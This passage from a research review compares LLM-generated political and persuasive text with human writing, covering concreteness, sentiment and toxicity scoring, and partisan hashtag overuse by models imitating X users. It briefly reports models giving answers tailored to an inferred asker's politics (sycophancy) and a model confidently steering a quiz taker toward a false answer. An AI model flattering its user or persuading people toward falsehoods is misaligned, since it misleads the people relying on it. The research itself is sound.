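| First-person pronouns | 35.3 | 62% | 108% | 127% |
| Passives with no agent | 7.8 | 53% | 89% | 98% |

GPT-4o used more than twice as many nominalisations as the human authors did, and the instruction-tuned Llama model used 1.5 times as many. The Llama base model used slightly fewer than the human authors. The smaller versions of both models had nearly the same rates as the larger ones. All six models date from 2024, but *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* lists several other studies that also found more nominalisations in generated text.

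In Reinhart and colleagues' data, nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs and adjectives) made up a larger share of all nouns in text by GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned Llama model than in text by people. Counting all nouns, including nominalisations, GPT-4o used about 9% more than people did, and the Llama model used about 2% fewer. These figures suggest a narrower difference than Reinhart and colleagues' description of the style as dense and noun-heavy.

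The figures also show that a model can use many nominalisations without writing formally in other ways. GPT-4o used few contractions and first-person pronouns, as a formal writer would. The instruction-tuned Llama model used more of both than people did, and still used many more nominalisations. A passive with no agent, such as "the clinic was closed", leaves out the decision-maker just as "the closure of the clinic" does, but GPT-4o used such passives about half as often as people did.

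If the same rates applied to 25-word posts, a hundred posts by people would contain about 37 nominalisations and a hundred by GPT-4o about 78. The study doesn't test this, since its texts are long and include no social media posts. It also can't show whether the models used fewer names, because it counts names and common nouns together as "other nouns". Replacing "Ortiz" with "the official" would leave that count unchanged.

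Nominalisations are an imperfect sign of ideological vocabulary. The software recognises them by endings such as -tion, -ment and -ness, so it would probably miss "freedom", "justice" and even "closure", and a post full of slogans could still score low. It would probably also count "election" unless a list of exceptions removed it.

Individual words in the study show why the different measures should be kept separate. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors did. The word raises a concreteness score because a tapestry is a physical object, and a program that equates rarity with specificity rates it as specific because it is rare. In a phrase like "the rich tapestry of our democracy", however, it is neither concrete nor specific.

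### Closer tests, and the effect of the task

Only one large study has applied a concreteness scale to civic writing from before and after a language model became available. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examined Change.org, a petition website that introduced a tool for drafting petitions from a short description. Its measure of title concreteness builds on an automated scale for news headlines developed in *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025), and uses the Brysbaert norms and software that tags names.

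The median title score fell from 3.63 across 237,020 petitions written before the tool to 3.50 across 182,229 written after it. The change is statistically clear but small, since whether a petition came before or after the tool explained only about 1% of the variation in scores. The later titles mix human and generated writing. In the countries that had the tool, a classifier estimated that about two thirds of petitions in one week of December 2023 came from it. The difference between purely human and purely generated titles is therefore probably larger.

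For other features, such as length, Corpus and colleagues compared countries that had the tool with Australia, which did not yet have it. The concreteness result comes only from a before-and-after comparison, so a shift in the causes people petitioned about could explain some of it.

Corpus and colleagues describe the later titles as less specific. The score alone can't establish this, because it would fall if the titles contained more abstract words, fewer names or both. They also found that "implement" and "establish" partly replaced common title verbs such as "stop" and "let". "Implement" is more formal than "stop", but no vaguer about what should happen.

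Other political evidence also concerns formality. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compared texts by poets and politicians with models' imitations of them and found that the imitations scored higher on "Analytic", a measure based on small words such as articles and pronouns that tends to rise in formal writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imitations of Donald Trump also scored 9.88 on the Gunning Fog Index, a rough estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, compared with 8.28 for the originals. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns and 14% more nouns in essays people wrote with models. None of these results shows that imitations contain fewer names or places.

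No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored generated political posts with concreteness norms and counted their named entities. The claim that models replace particulars with abstractions in posts therefore rests on the word lists from the nine-event study. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. It would measure the concreteness of nouns and verbs separately, the share of words the norms cover, and the number of names per hundred words. It would also need observed posts that researchers hadn't found by searching for names.

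Models also seem to associate abstract words with different things than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared people's answers with those of 21 models when asked what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions or inner states. They mentioned physical and sensory properties about as often as people did overall, but often for different words. Across the nouns, the best model's pattern of answers correlated at only 0.38 with the human pattern, while the estimated agreement between two groups of people was 0.97. A person who writes "justice" may be thinking of anger or shame, while a model may be more likely to continue with a word that often appears with it in speeches. Applying these results to posts is a guess, though, because the experiment included none.

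Some evidence suggests that LLM rewriting makes text more specific. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human text, from forum answers to academic papers, while keeping the meaning. The rewritten texts typically scored higher on specificity, measured by inverse document frequency. This measure gives rare words more weight, so a word like "tapestry" could raise the score as well as a name like "Ortiz".

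Huang and colleagues also found a difference that fits the claim about particulars better. In all eight collections, word frequencies beyond the 2,000 most common words fell more steeply in the rewritten texts than in the originals, which they interpret as a less varied rare vocabulary. Names of streets and local officials are part of that vocabulary, though the study doesn't count them separately. The model was rewriting existing texts, so its input contained the particulars, whereas ChatGPT received only a description of the event in the nine-event study.

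The task can matter as much as the model. Models asked to persuade often include many facts and figures, which are specific even when they describe things nobody could see or touch. "Turnout fell 12% in the county" would get a middling concreteness score at best, because the norms have no rating for "12%", but it makes a narrow claim that a reader can check.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) found that use of the "not X, but Y" construction also varied by genre. Three Claude models used it about twice as often as people did in speeches, and about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested, so the result is only suggestive.

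A prompt that asks for local detail would probably produce more names than one that asks for a social media post, but those names could be wrong. If a model without access to the board's minutes writes that "Councilwoman Reyes closed the Maple Street clinic", named-entity software will count two names even though both are invented.

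## Dramatic language, and how it differs from abuse

How dramatic a post sounds is separate from how detailed it is, how rude it is and how radical its politics are, although a furious post with an extreme demand is dramatic, rude and radical at once. Someone can name Ortiz, Elm Street and the number 14 bus in a post and still declare the end of democracy.

### The parts of dramatic language

Dramatic language raises the emotion, certainty or stakes of a claim. The emotion can be negative ("a devastating blow") or positive ("an incredible victory"). Moral words like "justice" and "betrayal" turn a disagreement into a question of right and wrong. Words such as "absolutely" and "completely" remove the room for doubt that hedges like "maybe" and "probably" leave. A writer can also raise the stakes, for example by presenting a decision about one fire hall as a decision about the survival of the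 republic.

The least visible part is presupposition, which means taking a claim for granted instead of asserting it. "Ortiz must stop silencing voters" presupposes that Ortiz has been silencing them. So does the opposite sentence, "Ortiz doesn't have to stop silencing voters". To dispute the accusation, a reader has to turn from what Ortiz should do to what Ortiz has done.

Toxicity is how rude, hostile or abusive a text is. Extremity is how far the author's position is from the middle of opinion. In the invented sentences below, the mild position is to delay closing the polling place until after the election, and the extreme one is to abolish the elected county board.

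| Dramatic? | Abusive? | Position | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Mild | "The board should wait until after November to close Elm Street." |
| Yes | No | Mild | "Our democracy is at stake. The board absolutely must wait until after November!" |
| No | Yes | Mild | "Ortiz is an idiot. Wait until after November." |
| Yes | Yes | Mild | "These parasites are strangling our democracy. Make them wait until after November!" |
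| No | No | Extreme | "I'd abolish the county board and have the governor appoint a manager." |
| Yes | No | Extreme | "Freedom will never be safe here until we abolish the county board." |
| No | Yes | Extreme | "Ortiz is an idiot and so are the other six. Abolish the board." |
| Yes | Yes | Extreme | "These parasites will destroy us all. Abolish the board now!" |

Tone and position can also change independently in real writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a model raised the number of neutral essays by nearly 70%. In another part of the study, three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars and roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language. A model can therefore make writing more emotional without making its position more extreme. *Large Language Models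 Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports the opposite combination on Reddit, where discussion became more ideologically divided but milder in tone after ChatGPT's release.

### What sentiment and toxicity scores measure

The dictionary of VADER, the sentiment program in the nine-event study, rates words between −4 and +4. After adjusting for features such as capital letters and negation, VADER converts the total, s, to a score between −1 and +1:

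score = s / √(s² + 15)

Suppose the dictionary rates "killed" at −3.5, "attacking" at −2, "freedom" at +3 and "dignity" at +2. The sentence "Police said the flood killed two people" has a total of −3.5 and a score of −0.67. "They are attacking our freedom and dignity" has a total of +3 and a score of +0.61. The flat report is scored as negative, while the dramatic accusation is scored as positive because it names the good things under attack.

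Ideological vocabulary is full of such words, so VADER can miss drama or give it the wrong sign. The generated posts about *Dobbs*, the only ones more positive than the observed posts, may have scored higher because they mentioned rights and freedoms, whatever their mood. The total also grows with the number of rated words, so a long post tends to score closer to −1 or +1 than a short post in the same mood.

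Toxic-bert, by contrast, is a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled for insults, obscenity, threats, and attacks on someone's identity. A high score means that a text resembles the comments people marked as toxic. "They are silencing our voices" contains no insult or swear word, so it should score low despite its dramatic language. Similarly, the posts that Gunjan and colleagues generated about the Black Lives Matter protests were negative but almost free of toxicity.

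A toxicity classifier may score a complaint about abuse as abuse if it quotes the abusive words, as in "Ortiz called the nurses 'stupid parasites' on Tuesday." It may also miss hostility expressed in polite words, such as "People like that have no place in this county." Both the classifier and VADER can mis-score sarcasm. "Great job, Ortiz. My 80-year-old neighbour just loves a three-mile walk" would probably get a positive sentiment score and a low toxicity score, though its author is plainly angry. If people are more sarcastic than models, VADER would overstate how positive observed posts are and exaggerate the sentiment gap for events such as the 2024 election.

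Several of the studies below use another dictionary program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which counts the words in a text that belong to categories such as positive tone or moral language. It covers more aspects of dramatic language than VADER does, but it has the same trouble with sarcasm and quotation.

### Emotion and moral words in donation appeals

A fair test of whether models write more dramatically than people would give both the same task. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, came close to this by asking people and GPT-4.5 to write posts for X, of up to 280 characters, seeking donations to six American cancer research charities. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students trained in behavioural science, who received the same instructions as the model, including permission to use "emotionally engaging language".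 In the second, 164 members of the American public wrote the human appeals and competed for $10 bonuses.

The generated appeals had a more positive tone than the human ones, with a Cohen's d of 1.22 against the trained writers and 1.03 against the public. They also contained more emotional language overall (1.11 and 1.02) and more moral language (0.86 and 1.09). These differences are all large, but negative tone hardly differed. Both the students and the model were allowed to be emotional, so the wording of the request can't by itself explain why the model's appeals were more emotional.

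The second experiment reused the generated appeals from the first, so it shows that the result holds for another group of human writers but adds no new evidence about the model. If the generated appeals were all much alike, a modest difference in the number of moral words could produce a large d.

These were charity appeals rather than political posts, although the writers tailored most of them to readers of a certain age, sex, religiosity and political leaning. People expect emotional and moral language in charity appeals, and it may have helped here. Readers could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, they gave an average of 14.2% of it to each generated appeal and 12.7% to each human one. In the second, they gave 13.3% and 10.5%.

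### Certainty in persuasive chats

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty in conversations about quiz questions. A persuader chatted with a quiz taker and argued for one of two answers, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a £10 bonus for being persuasive. A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. Most of the questions were about trivia or short-term forecasts, though the second experiment included conspiracy theories.

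The researchers counted three kinds of words. Maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "totally", express the highest degree of something, boosters, such as "very", express a high degree, and hedges express doubt. Both models used more maximizers than people did, and people hedged about 40% more often than the models. Claude used fewer boosters than people, but the list of boosters includes "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses. Claude's messages did not differ significantly from people's in emotional tone, so a model can sound more certain without sounding more emotional.

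The difference in maximizers was small in absolute terms. Claude used about 0.15 more per 100 words than people did, or roughly one extra for every ten of its 70-word chats. However, the list of eight maximizers leaves out "definitely". In the sample chats that Liu and colleagues published, that word appears in five of the eight by models and none of the four by people. In one chat, DeepSeek urged a quiz taker to "definitely go with false" on the true statement that Darwin sailed on the Beagle. A longer list might have shown a larger difference. The hedge list is too broad, because it includes "about" and "should" and so counts some sentences that express no doubt.

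When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Of the five features the researchers tested together, only maximizers statistically accounted for part of Claude's advantage, about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but persuaded fewer people. Wording that expresses certainty therefore explains at most a small part of Claude's advantage.

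### Presupposed claims in political speeches

*ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) examines presupposition in political texts, but the texts are speeches in French and Italian. The researchers took two speeches each by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein. They gave ChatGPT-4 the opening lines of each speech and asked it to continue as that politician, on immigration or the European Union. They then searched all 16 texts for presuppositions that could lead the audience to accept a questionable or ideologically loaded claim without noticing it.

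ChatGPT's texts contained more loaded presuppositions per thousand words than the politicians' speeches, and they relied heavily on verbs that describe a change. "Build a Europe that listens", for instance, presupposes that the present Europe does not listen. The researchers counted loaded uses of six such verbs, including those for "defend", "protect", "build" and "reinforce". They found 51 in ChatGPT's texts and 18 in the politicians' speeches, which were longer. Adjusted for length, ChatGPT's rate was about four times as high. ChatGPT used "protect" this way ten times, while the politicians never did.

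The gap varied greatly between politicians. ChatGPT used the verbs 17 times when imitating Schlein, compared with twice in Schlein's own texts, and 13 times when imitating Macron, compared with ten in his. The researchers chose the six verbs from those common in the texts they were comparing, which may have favoured verbs that ChatGPT tends to use. Deciding whether a presupposition is loaded also takes judgement. Two of the researchers identified loaded presuppositions separately and discarded the cases they could not agree on.

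The politicians' presuppositions were often attacks. Schlein spoke of "your inhuman decree", which takes for granted that the decree exists and that it is inhuman. ChatGPT's presuppositions mostly conveyed an attitude to an issue and seldom criticised an opponent. Its speeches were therefore more loaded in one way but less hostile. Garassino and colleagues suggest that training the model to avoid adversarial language may have reduced the hostility, though they could not test this.

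### Which way the intensity goes

The added emotion was positive in the donation appeals but negative in most of the crisis posts that Gunjan and colleagues generated, which suggests that models intensify emotion in whichever direction the task implies. Imitations of politicians' tweets allow a closer look, because the format stays the same while the person changes. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, three models wrote 3,000 tweets each in the style of Donald Trump and of Barack Obama. The table shows the median LIWC tone score, where 0 is the most negative and 100 the most positive.

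| Politician | Original tweets | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 20.23 | 75.77 | 3.20 | 33.54 |
| Obama | 20.23 | 96.74 | 88.66 | 78.39 |

Trump and Obama have such different styles that their tweets are unlikely to have exactly the same median tone by chance. The shared figure is probably the score LIWC gives to a text with no emotional words, or with equal amounts of positive and negative ones. If so, the typical original tweet was emotionally neutral by this measure, and the models added emotion to it. Gemini made Trump sound grim and Obama upbeat. In a tweet of about 16 words, one or two emotional words can change the score this much.

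GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern as well. Its imitations of Trump were much more positive than his own tweets, although a grim, combative tone is a large part of his public image. The paper attributes such results to a general positivity bias, but Gemini's imitations of Trump contradict this. A model may have a default tone that only some tasks override. The tweets also show that drama and formality can vary separately. GPT-4o and Gemini scored lower than both politicians on LIWC's "Analytic" measure of formal style, so the higher scores reported for that paper's imitations apply mainly to the poems.

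Stories written to provoke anger are an example of grim intensity. Ghosal (2026), in *Automating victimhood in rage baits*, studied stories about migrants that ChatGPT wrote in English and Bengali. The stories piled up similar, loosely connected episodes to establish that a character was innocent or corrupt. In such a story, a migrant might return a lost wallet, feed a stray dog, and then give up a seat on the bus. Each sentence could be calm and free of abuse, and a program that scores individual words would miss much of the drama because it comes from repetition.

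Other research describes model prose as flat, like the neutral replies to climate posts that Xu and colleagues found. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compared the emotions that people and three models associated with political words. People's associations reflected the hostility between American parties, while two models showed only mild differences and the third, Claude Haiku, was largely neutral. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that simulated reactions to events differ from observed ones, especially in fear and anger.

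These findings limit where the pattern applies more than they contradict it. Word associations and replies to strangers don't require the model to play a part, whereas a charity appeal or a partisan's post about a crisis does. But it is easy to decide which direction a task implies after seeing the result. In a stricter test, researchers would predict the direction beforehand, then give people and models the same instructions for writing hopeful, neutral and angry posts about the same event.

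*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) tested part of this by asking models directly for emotional arguments. People rated the original arguments at −0.45 on average for emotional appeal, and they rated 30 of 32 sets of generated versions higher. The average rose to 0.10 when models were told to add imagery, but only to −0.13 when they were told to use vivid language. Since the models could write emotional prose when asked, the flatness in the other studies probably reflects the tasks more than the models' ability.

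## Many political voices reduced to a few partisan markers

Suppose 500 people reply to the news about the Elm Street polling place. Some complain about the bus, some defend Ortiz, one asks why nobody considered the library, and several joke about the fire hall's chili suppers. A model asked for 500 replies might write 300 about silenced voices and 200 about election integrity. Any one of them could pass for a real reply, but together they leave out most of the ways people talked about the closure. This is compression, the reduction of many distinct ways of talking about an issue to a few recurring ones. Readers can't detect it by judging posts one at a time, which is why Gunjan and colleagues argue for auditing whole collections.

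### Counting distinct words

A simple measure of variety is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the number of all its words. "They say no and we say no" has seven words, five of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.71. The ratio falls as a collection grows, because common words keep coming back. Taking logarithms weakens this effect:

LogTTR = log(distinct words) / log(all words)

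If a collection of 100,000 words has 8,000 distinct words, its LogTTR is 8.99 / 11.51 = 0.78. If another collection of the same length has 5,000, its LogTTR is 8.52 / 11.51 = 0.74. The difference of 0.04 looks negligible, although the second collection has over a third fewer distinct words.

Collections must also be about the same size for a fair comparison. The first 10,000 words of the repetitive collection might include 2,000 distinct ones, which gives a LogTTR of 0.83, higher than the score of the full varied collection.

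Generated text often looks varied when researchers measure one text at a time. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 generated texts with 240 written by people. The generated texts scored higher for variety on a measure designed to adjust for text length (42.99 against 38.49), and people were more than twice as likely to repeat a word soon after using it. Huang and colleagues also found a higher type-token ratio within generated documents in every collection they tested.

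The order reverses in large collections. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared collections of about 8 million words and found that human text had the higher ratio for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words. The frequency curves were similar for single words and diverged more for longer sequences. A model can therefore avoid using "voices" twice in one post and still write "silencing our voices" in every third post. LogTTR, which counts single words, would miss much of that repetition.

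Some of the repetition comes from using a single model. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human news writers used about twice as many different vocabulary items as any one model, but a sample from all the models combined was more varied than the human sample. Using several models to simulate a public could probably recover some vocabulary, though the models might still use the same slogans.

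### Imitations of 1,186 users of X

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, by Jacopo Nudo and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on political replies. They chose 1,186 users, each with at least 50 earlier tweets, from a public dataset of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 American presidential election. They then had six models reply to the tweets these users had answered, so each generated reply can be compared with the user's own.

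The models were a larger and a smaller one from each of three families: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3; Mistral models with 123 billion and 7 billion parameters; and DeepSeek V3 and a small DeepSeek V2. Each model wrote under two conditions. In one, it received only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In the other, it received the user's name, profile text and 30 of their tweets, but not their leaning.

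Both prompts set a limit of 100 characters, which leaves little room for specific details. More than a quarter of the human replies exceeded this limit. The limit also makes generated replies more uniform in length, so their narrower range of lengths is weak evidence of compression.

To measure vocabulary diversity, the researchers removed hashtags and very common words, then added replies to a growing collection in random order and calculated LogTTR as it grew. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The generated replies usually scored higher than the human ones at first and lower by the end, especially when the replies favoured a party. Giving the models a user's tweets brought most of them closer to the human curve.

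The study's supplementary counts include some collections of nearly equal size that can be compared directly. The table covers replies that a classifier labelled pro-Republican. The LogTTR values are calculated from the counts.

| Writer | All words | Distinct words | LogTTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11,550 | 4,434 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3, with the user's tweets | 11,782 | 3,671 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3, leaning only | 12,748 | 2,793 | 0.84 |
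| Mistral 7B, with the user's tweets | 13,208 | 5,185 | 0.90 |

When given the users' tweets, DeepSeek V3 used 17% fewer distinct words than people did. When given only a political leaning, it used 37% fewer, even though it wrote more. The largest gap in distinct words was in politically neutral replies, where Gemma 3, given only a leaning, used 2,282 and people used 5,476 in almost the same amount of text.

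Mistral 7B's vocabulary was as varied as people's, so a narrow vocabulary is common in these results but not universal. Its variety may be partly accidental. One of its replies, which the researchers excluded for length, was mostly a string of more than twenty different emojis. The small DeepSeek model discussed how to build a Twitter simulation instead of writing a tweet. Shorter failures of this kind would have stayed in the collections and added unusual words.

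### Agents that never leave the argument

Nudo and colleagues also measured how often the imitations took a side, using a classifier that labelled each message as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0). To group the users, they averaged the scores of 50 of each user's earlier messages. Users with an average above 0.25 went into the Republican group, those below −0.25 into the Democratic group, and the rest into the neutral group.

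When DeepSeek V3 imitated Republican users and knew only their leaning, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican. When it was given the users' own tweets, the figure rose to 95%. For neutral users, the tweets lowered the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. The tweets helped the model match partisans' views, but also led it to take a side when imitating people who usually didn't.

To compare this behaviour with real users' behaviour, the researchers calculated an ideological consistency score. Each reply's loss is half the distance between its label and the user's group, and the score is one minus the average loss.

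Suppose a Republican user writes ten replies, of which four support Trump, five are neutral and one sides with the Democrats. Each pro-Trump reply has a loss of 0, each neutral reply 0.5, and the pro-Democratic reply 1. The average loss is 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. A model imitating this person scores 0.95 if it writes nine pro-Trump replies and one neutral one. This extra consistency is a fault in an imitation, because a real Republican sometimes asks what time the polls close or complains about their own candidate, and the model's replies include almost nothing of that kind.

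When given the users' tweets, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models scored well above people for both parties, while Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the human scores. But a model and a person could get the same score with different replies, since three pro-Trump replies and seven neutral ones would also give 0.65. The scale is narrower for neutral users, because a partisan reply is only one step away from neutral and their score can't fall below 0.5. DeepSeek's drop from 71% to 13% neutral replies would lower its score only from about 0.86 to 0.57.

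The number of replies under each label gives a clearer picture of the whole collection.

| Writer | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3, leaning only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3, with the user's tweets | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaning only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the user's tweets | 42% | 36% | 22% |

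Nearly half of the human replies were neutral, compared with 8% of DeepSeek's when it had the users' tweets. When it had only each user's political leaning, DeepSeek came close to the human proportions, though it often attributed the wrong view to individual users. The tweets therefore helped DeepSeek imitate individuals but made its replies less realistic as a group. A researcher who checked only whether each simulated Republican sounded Republican would have preferred the version with few neutral replies.

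Automatic labels probably exaggerate this result. The researchers counted a message as neutral unless it explicitly supported a party or its candidates. People replying in a thread can leave their side unstated, so a classifier may label "lol sure, like last time" as neutral even though any reader of the thread would know which side the writer is on. If models state party support explicitly more often than people do, some of the measured difference reflects explicitness rather than opinion. The "neutral" group also combines people who seldom mention parties with people who attack both equally often.

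The example tweets were skewed toward politics because they came from a dataset about the election. If a user posted mostly about baseball, the examples would still have included only their tweets about Trump and Harris. The researchers acknowledge that a fuller history might have changed the results. They also collected only single replies, so the study can't show whether an agent would soften, change the subject or give up during a longer argument, as people do.

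One published pair of replies shows that a model can match a user's political side without addressing the tweet it is replying to. The original tweet scolded non-voters and people protesting against Biden for endangering democracy. The real user warned that voting for Biden would lead to people losing their rights. Gemma 3, imitating that user, began with "Exactly!", as if it agreed, and then attacked "the radical left" and "Sleepy Joe". Both replies are partisan and neither is detailed, but only the user's answers the tweet.

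### Hashtags and emojis

Partisan hashtags are the clearest markers in the study. About 4% of the pro-Democratic replies written by people contained a hashtag. The study gives 5% for pro-Republican replies, but it gives exactly the same figure for emojis, so one of the two is probably a mistake. The models used hashtags far more often. The table shows the percentage of their replies that contained at least one.

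| Model | Leaning only, Democratic | Leaning only, Republican | With tweets, Democratic | With tweets, Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 30% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 | 51% | 49% | 32% | 28% |
| Mistral 123B | 34% | 40% | 51% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 82% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83% | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V2 7B | 70% | 69% | 66% | 58% |

Nudo and colleagues write that models overused hashtags and emojis most when they were given the users' tweets. Their counts support this for emojis, which became more common for five of the six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's pro-Republican replies with emojis, for example, rose from 15% to 64%. But hashtags became less common in both camps for four of the models. The real tweets seem to have led those models to use fewer hashtags, though still more than people do.

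Some hashtags, including #MAGA, #MAGA2024 and #KamalaHarris2024, appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in human ones. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common. DeepSeek used more idiosyncratic tags, such as #oldmantrump, slightly less often than people did. This shift from odd or sarcastic tags to official campaign slogans reduces the variety of political expression.

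The factor of 10 to 15 should be compared with DeepSeek's overall use of hashtags. Its pro-Democratic replies were about 19 times as likely as people's to contain any hashtag, and its pro-Republican replies about 11 times as likely. The excess of #MAGA may therefore come mostly from a general tendency to add hashtags rather than a preference for that one. The ratios for single tags are also unstable because so few human replies contained any hashtags. The comparison also leaves out tags that people used and the model never did, which would be the best evidence of lost variety.

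The researchers attribute the overuse to training that favours conspicuous political words, but they did not test this explanation. Better prompts can reduce the overuse. Pagan and colleagues found that when models had only a description of the user, the numbers of hashtags and emojis were among the best clues for recognising generated replies on X. Under the best settings, both clues lost most of their importance, and average word length became the strongest clue.

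### Toxicity with and without examples

About 5% of the human replies in the X study were toxic, scoring above 0.6 on Perspective API, a widely used classifier. All six models produced few toxic replies when given only a political leaning. Toxicity increased when they were given the users' tweets, and Google's two models exceeded the human level.

This differs from the nine-event study, in which ChatGPT wrote about the same election without any examples and its posts were much more toxic than observed ones. The two studies used different models, prompts and classifiers, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the difference. The nine-event result does show that a model can write toxic posts without being shown rude examples.

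Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a reply were a typical tweet by the same person, it would fall in the upper half about half the time and exceed all 30 about once in 31. Replies from nearly all the models tended to fall in the upper half, and those from the Google models peaked sharply at the very top. The models appear to have matched the tone of a user's angriest tweets instead of the usual ones.

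The ranking has no human control, though, and people may also be ruder when they answer a provocative political tweet than when they post on their own. Ranking the user's real reply against the same 30 tweets would show how much of the increase came from replying to such a tweet. Until then, the share of toxic replies is the safer evidence, and it shows an excess only for Google's models.

### Are right-leaning users caricatured more?

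Nudo and colleagues conclude that models caricature users on both sides, and right-leaning users more. They base this partly on a chart of individual hashtags, which shows slightly more overuse in pro-Republican replies. But the study's counts show that when the models had the users' tweets, all six used hashtags in a larger share of pro-Democratic replies than of pro-Republican ones, while people apparently used them more in pro-Republican replies. DeepSeek's excess over the human rate was therefore larger on the Democratic side, unless the correct human figure for Republicans, which is in doubt, is below about 3%.

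The number of partisan replies also makes it hard to call the distortion mainly Republican. People wrote 782 pro-Democratic and 1,234 pro-Republican replies. When given the users' tweets, every model wrote at least about twice as many pro-Democratic replies as pro-Republican ones, so most of the lost neutrality became support for Democrats. These counts can't show whether Democratic users became more partisan or the models pushed neutral users to the left.

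Other studies have found asymmetries in different behaviour. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models with a right-leaning persona endorsed messages containing persuasion techniques most strongly, while left-leaning and neutral personas gave scores similar to each other. That would be exaggeration only if right-leaning people endorse such messages less strongly than the models do.

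*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied who was asking. Six models gave the answer that Democrats prefer 75% of the time by default, 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat, and 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican. Their answers shifted 56 points for the Republican and 12 for the Democrat. If models respond to an assigned role as they do to an asker, playing a Republican would move them further from their default than playing a Democrat, which might leave more room to overshoot. But the study measured how models adapt to an asker, which is a different task from imitating one.

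*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a fixed asymmetry between simulated Democrats and Republicans. The researchers built personas from respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. With full personas, which stated the person's party, vote, and loved and hated groups, simulated Democrats and Republicans had an equally strong preference for following members of their own party. A difference appeared only as the researchers removed the partisan statements. After they had removed all of them, 46.0% of the Democrats and 22.4% of the Republicans said they would follow someone from the other party.

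Michailidis and colleagues compare these figures with a study of Twitter during the 2012 elections, in which 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives followed the other side. By that standard, the simulated Republicans were nearly right and the simulated Democrats were too open. The benchmark is old and covers only people who followed politicians, so it can't settle how accurate the simulations were. Still, the same models went from symmetric to asymmetric results when a few sentences in the prompt changed. The claim that models caricature the right more is therefore best treated as specific to particular prompts and measures.

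### Tests on newer models

The X study appeared in a journal in January 2026, according to its publication record, but all three companies have since replaced the models it tested. No 2026 study appears to have repeated, on the newest models, its full comparison of vocabulary, hashtags and neutral replies, though several cover parts of it.

Michailidis and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini for their main figures and report consistent results with gpt-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model. They asked each persona to rate both parties from 0 to 100. With full personas, the gap between the two ratings was about 15 points larger than among the survey respondents. Removing the lists of loved and hated groups from the personas reduced the gap to the survey's level.

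Those lists came from the respondents' own extreme ratings, so the exaggeration began with accurate information. A person who rated the other party at 5 out of 100 may go weeks without thinking about that party, but the prompt includes the hatred every time the model answers. With the full personas, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. The range of opinions was therefore compressed, but the study did not measure whether the agents also used the same words.

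Two other studies examined wording more directly. *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026) found that Gemini's imitations of Reddit users were angrier and less joyful than the real comments, although they matched the users' sentence structure fairly well. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), Münker, Schwager and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B, a small open model, three earlier exchanges by a real user and asked it for the next reply. They tested 1,000 replies in English and 1,000 in German, all from political discussions on X.

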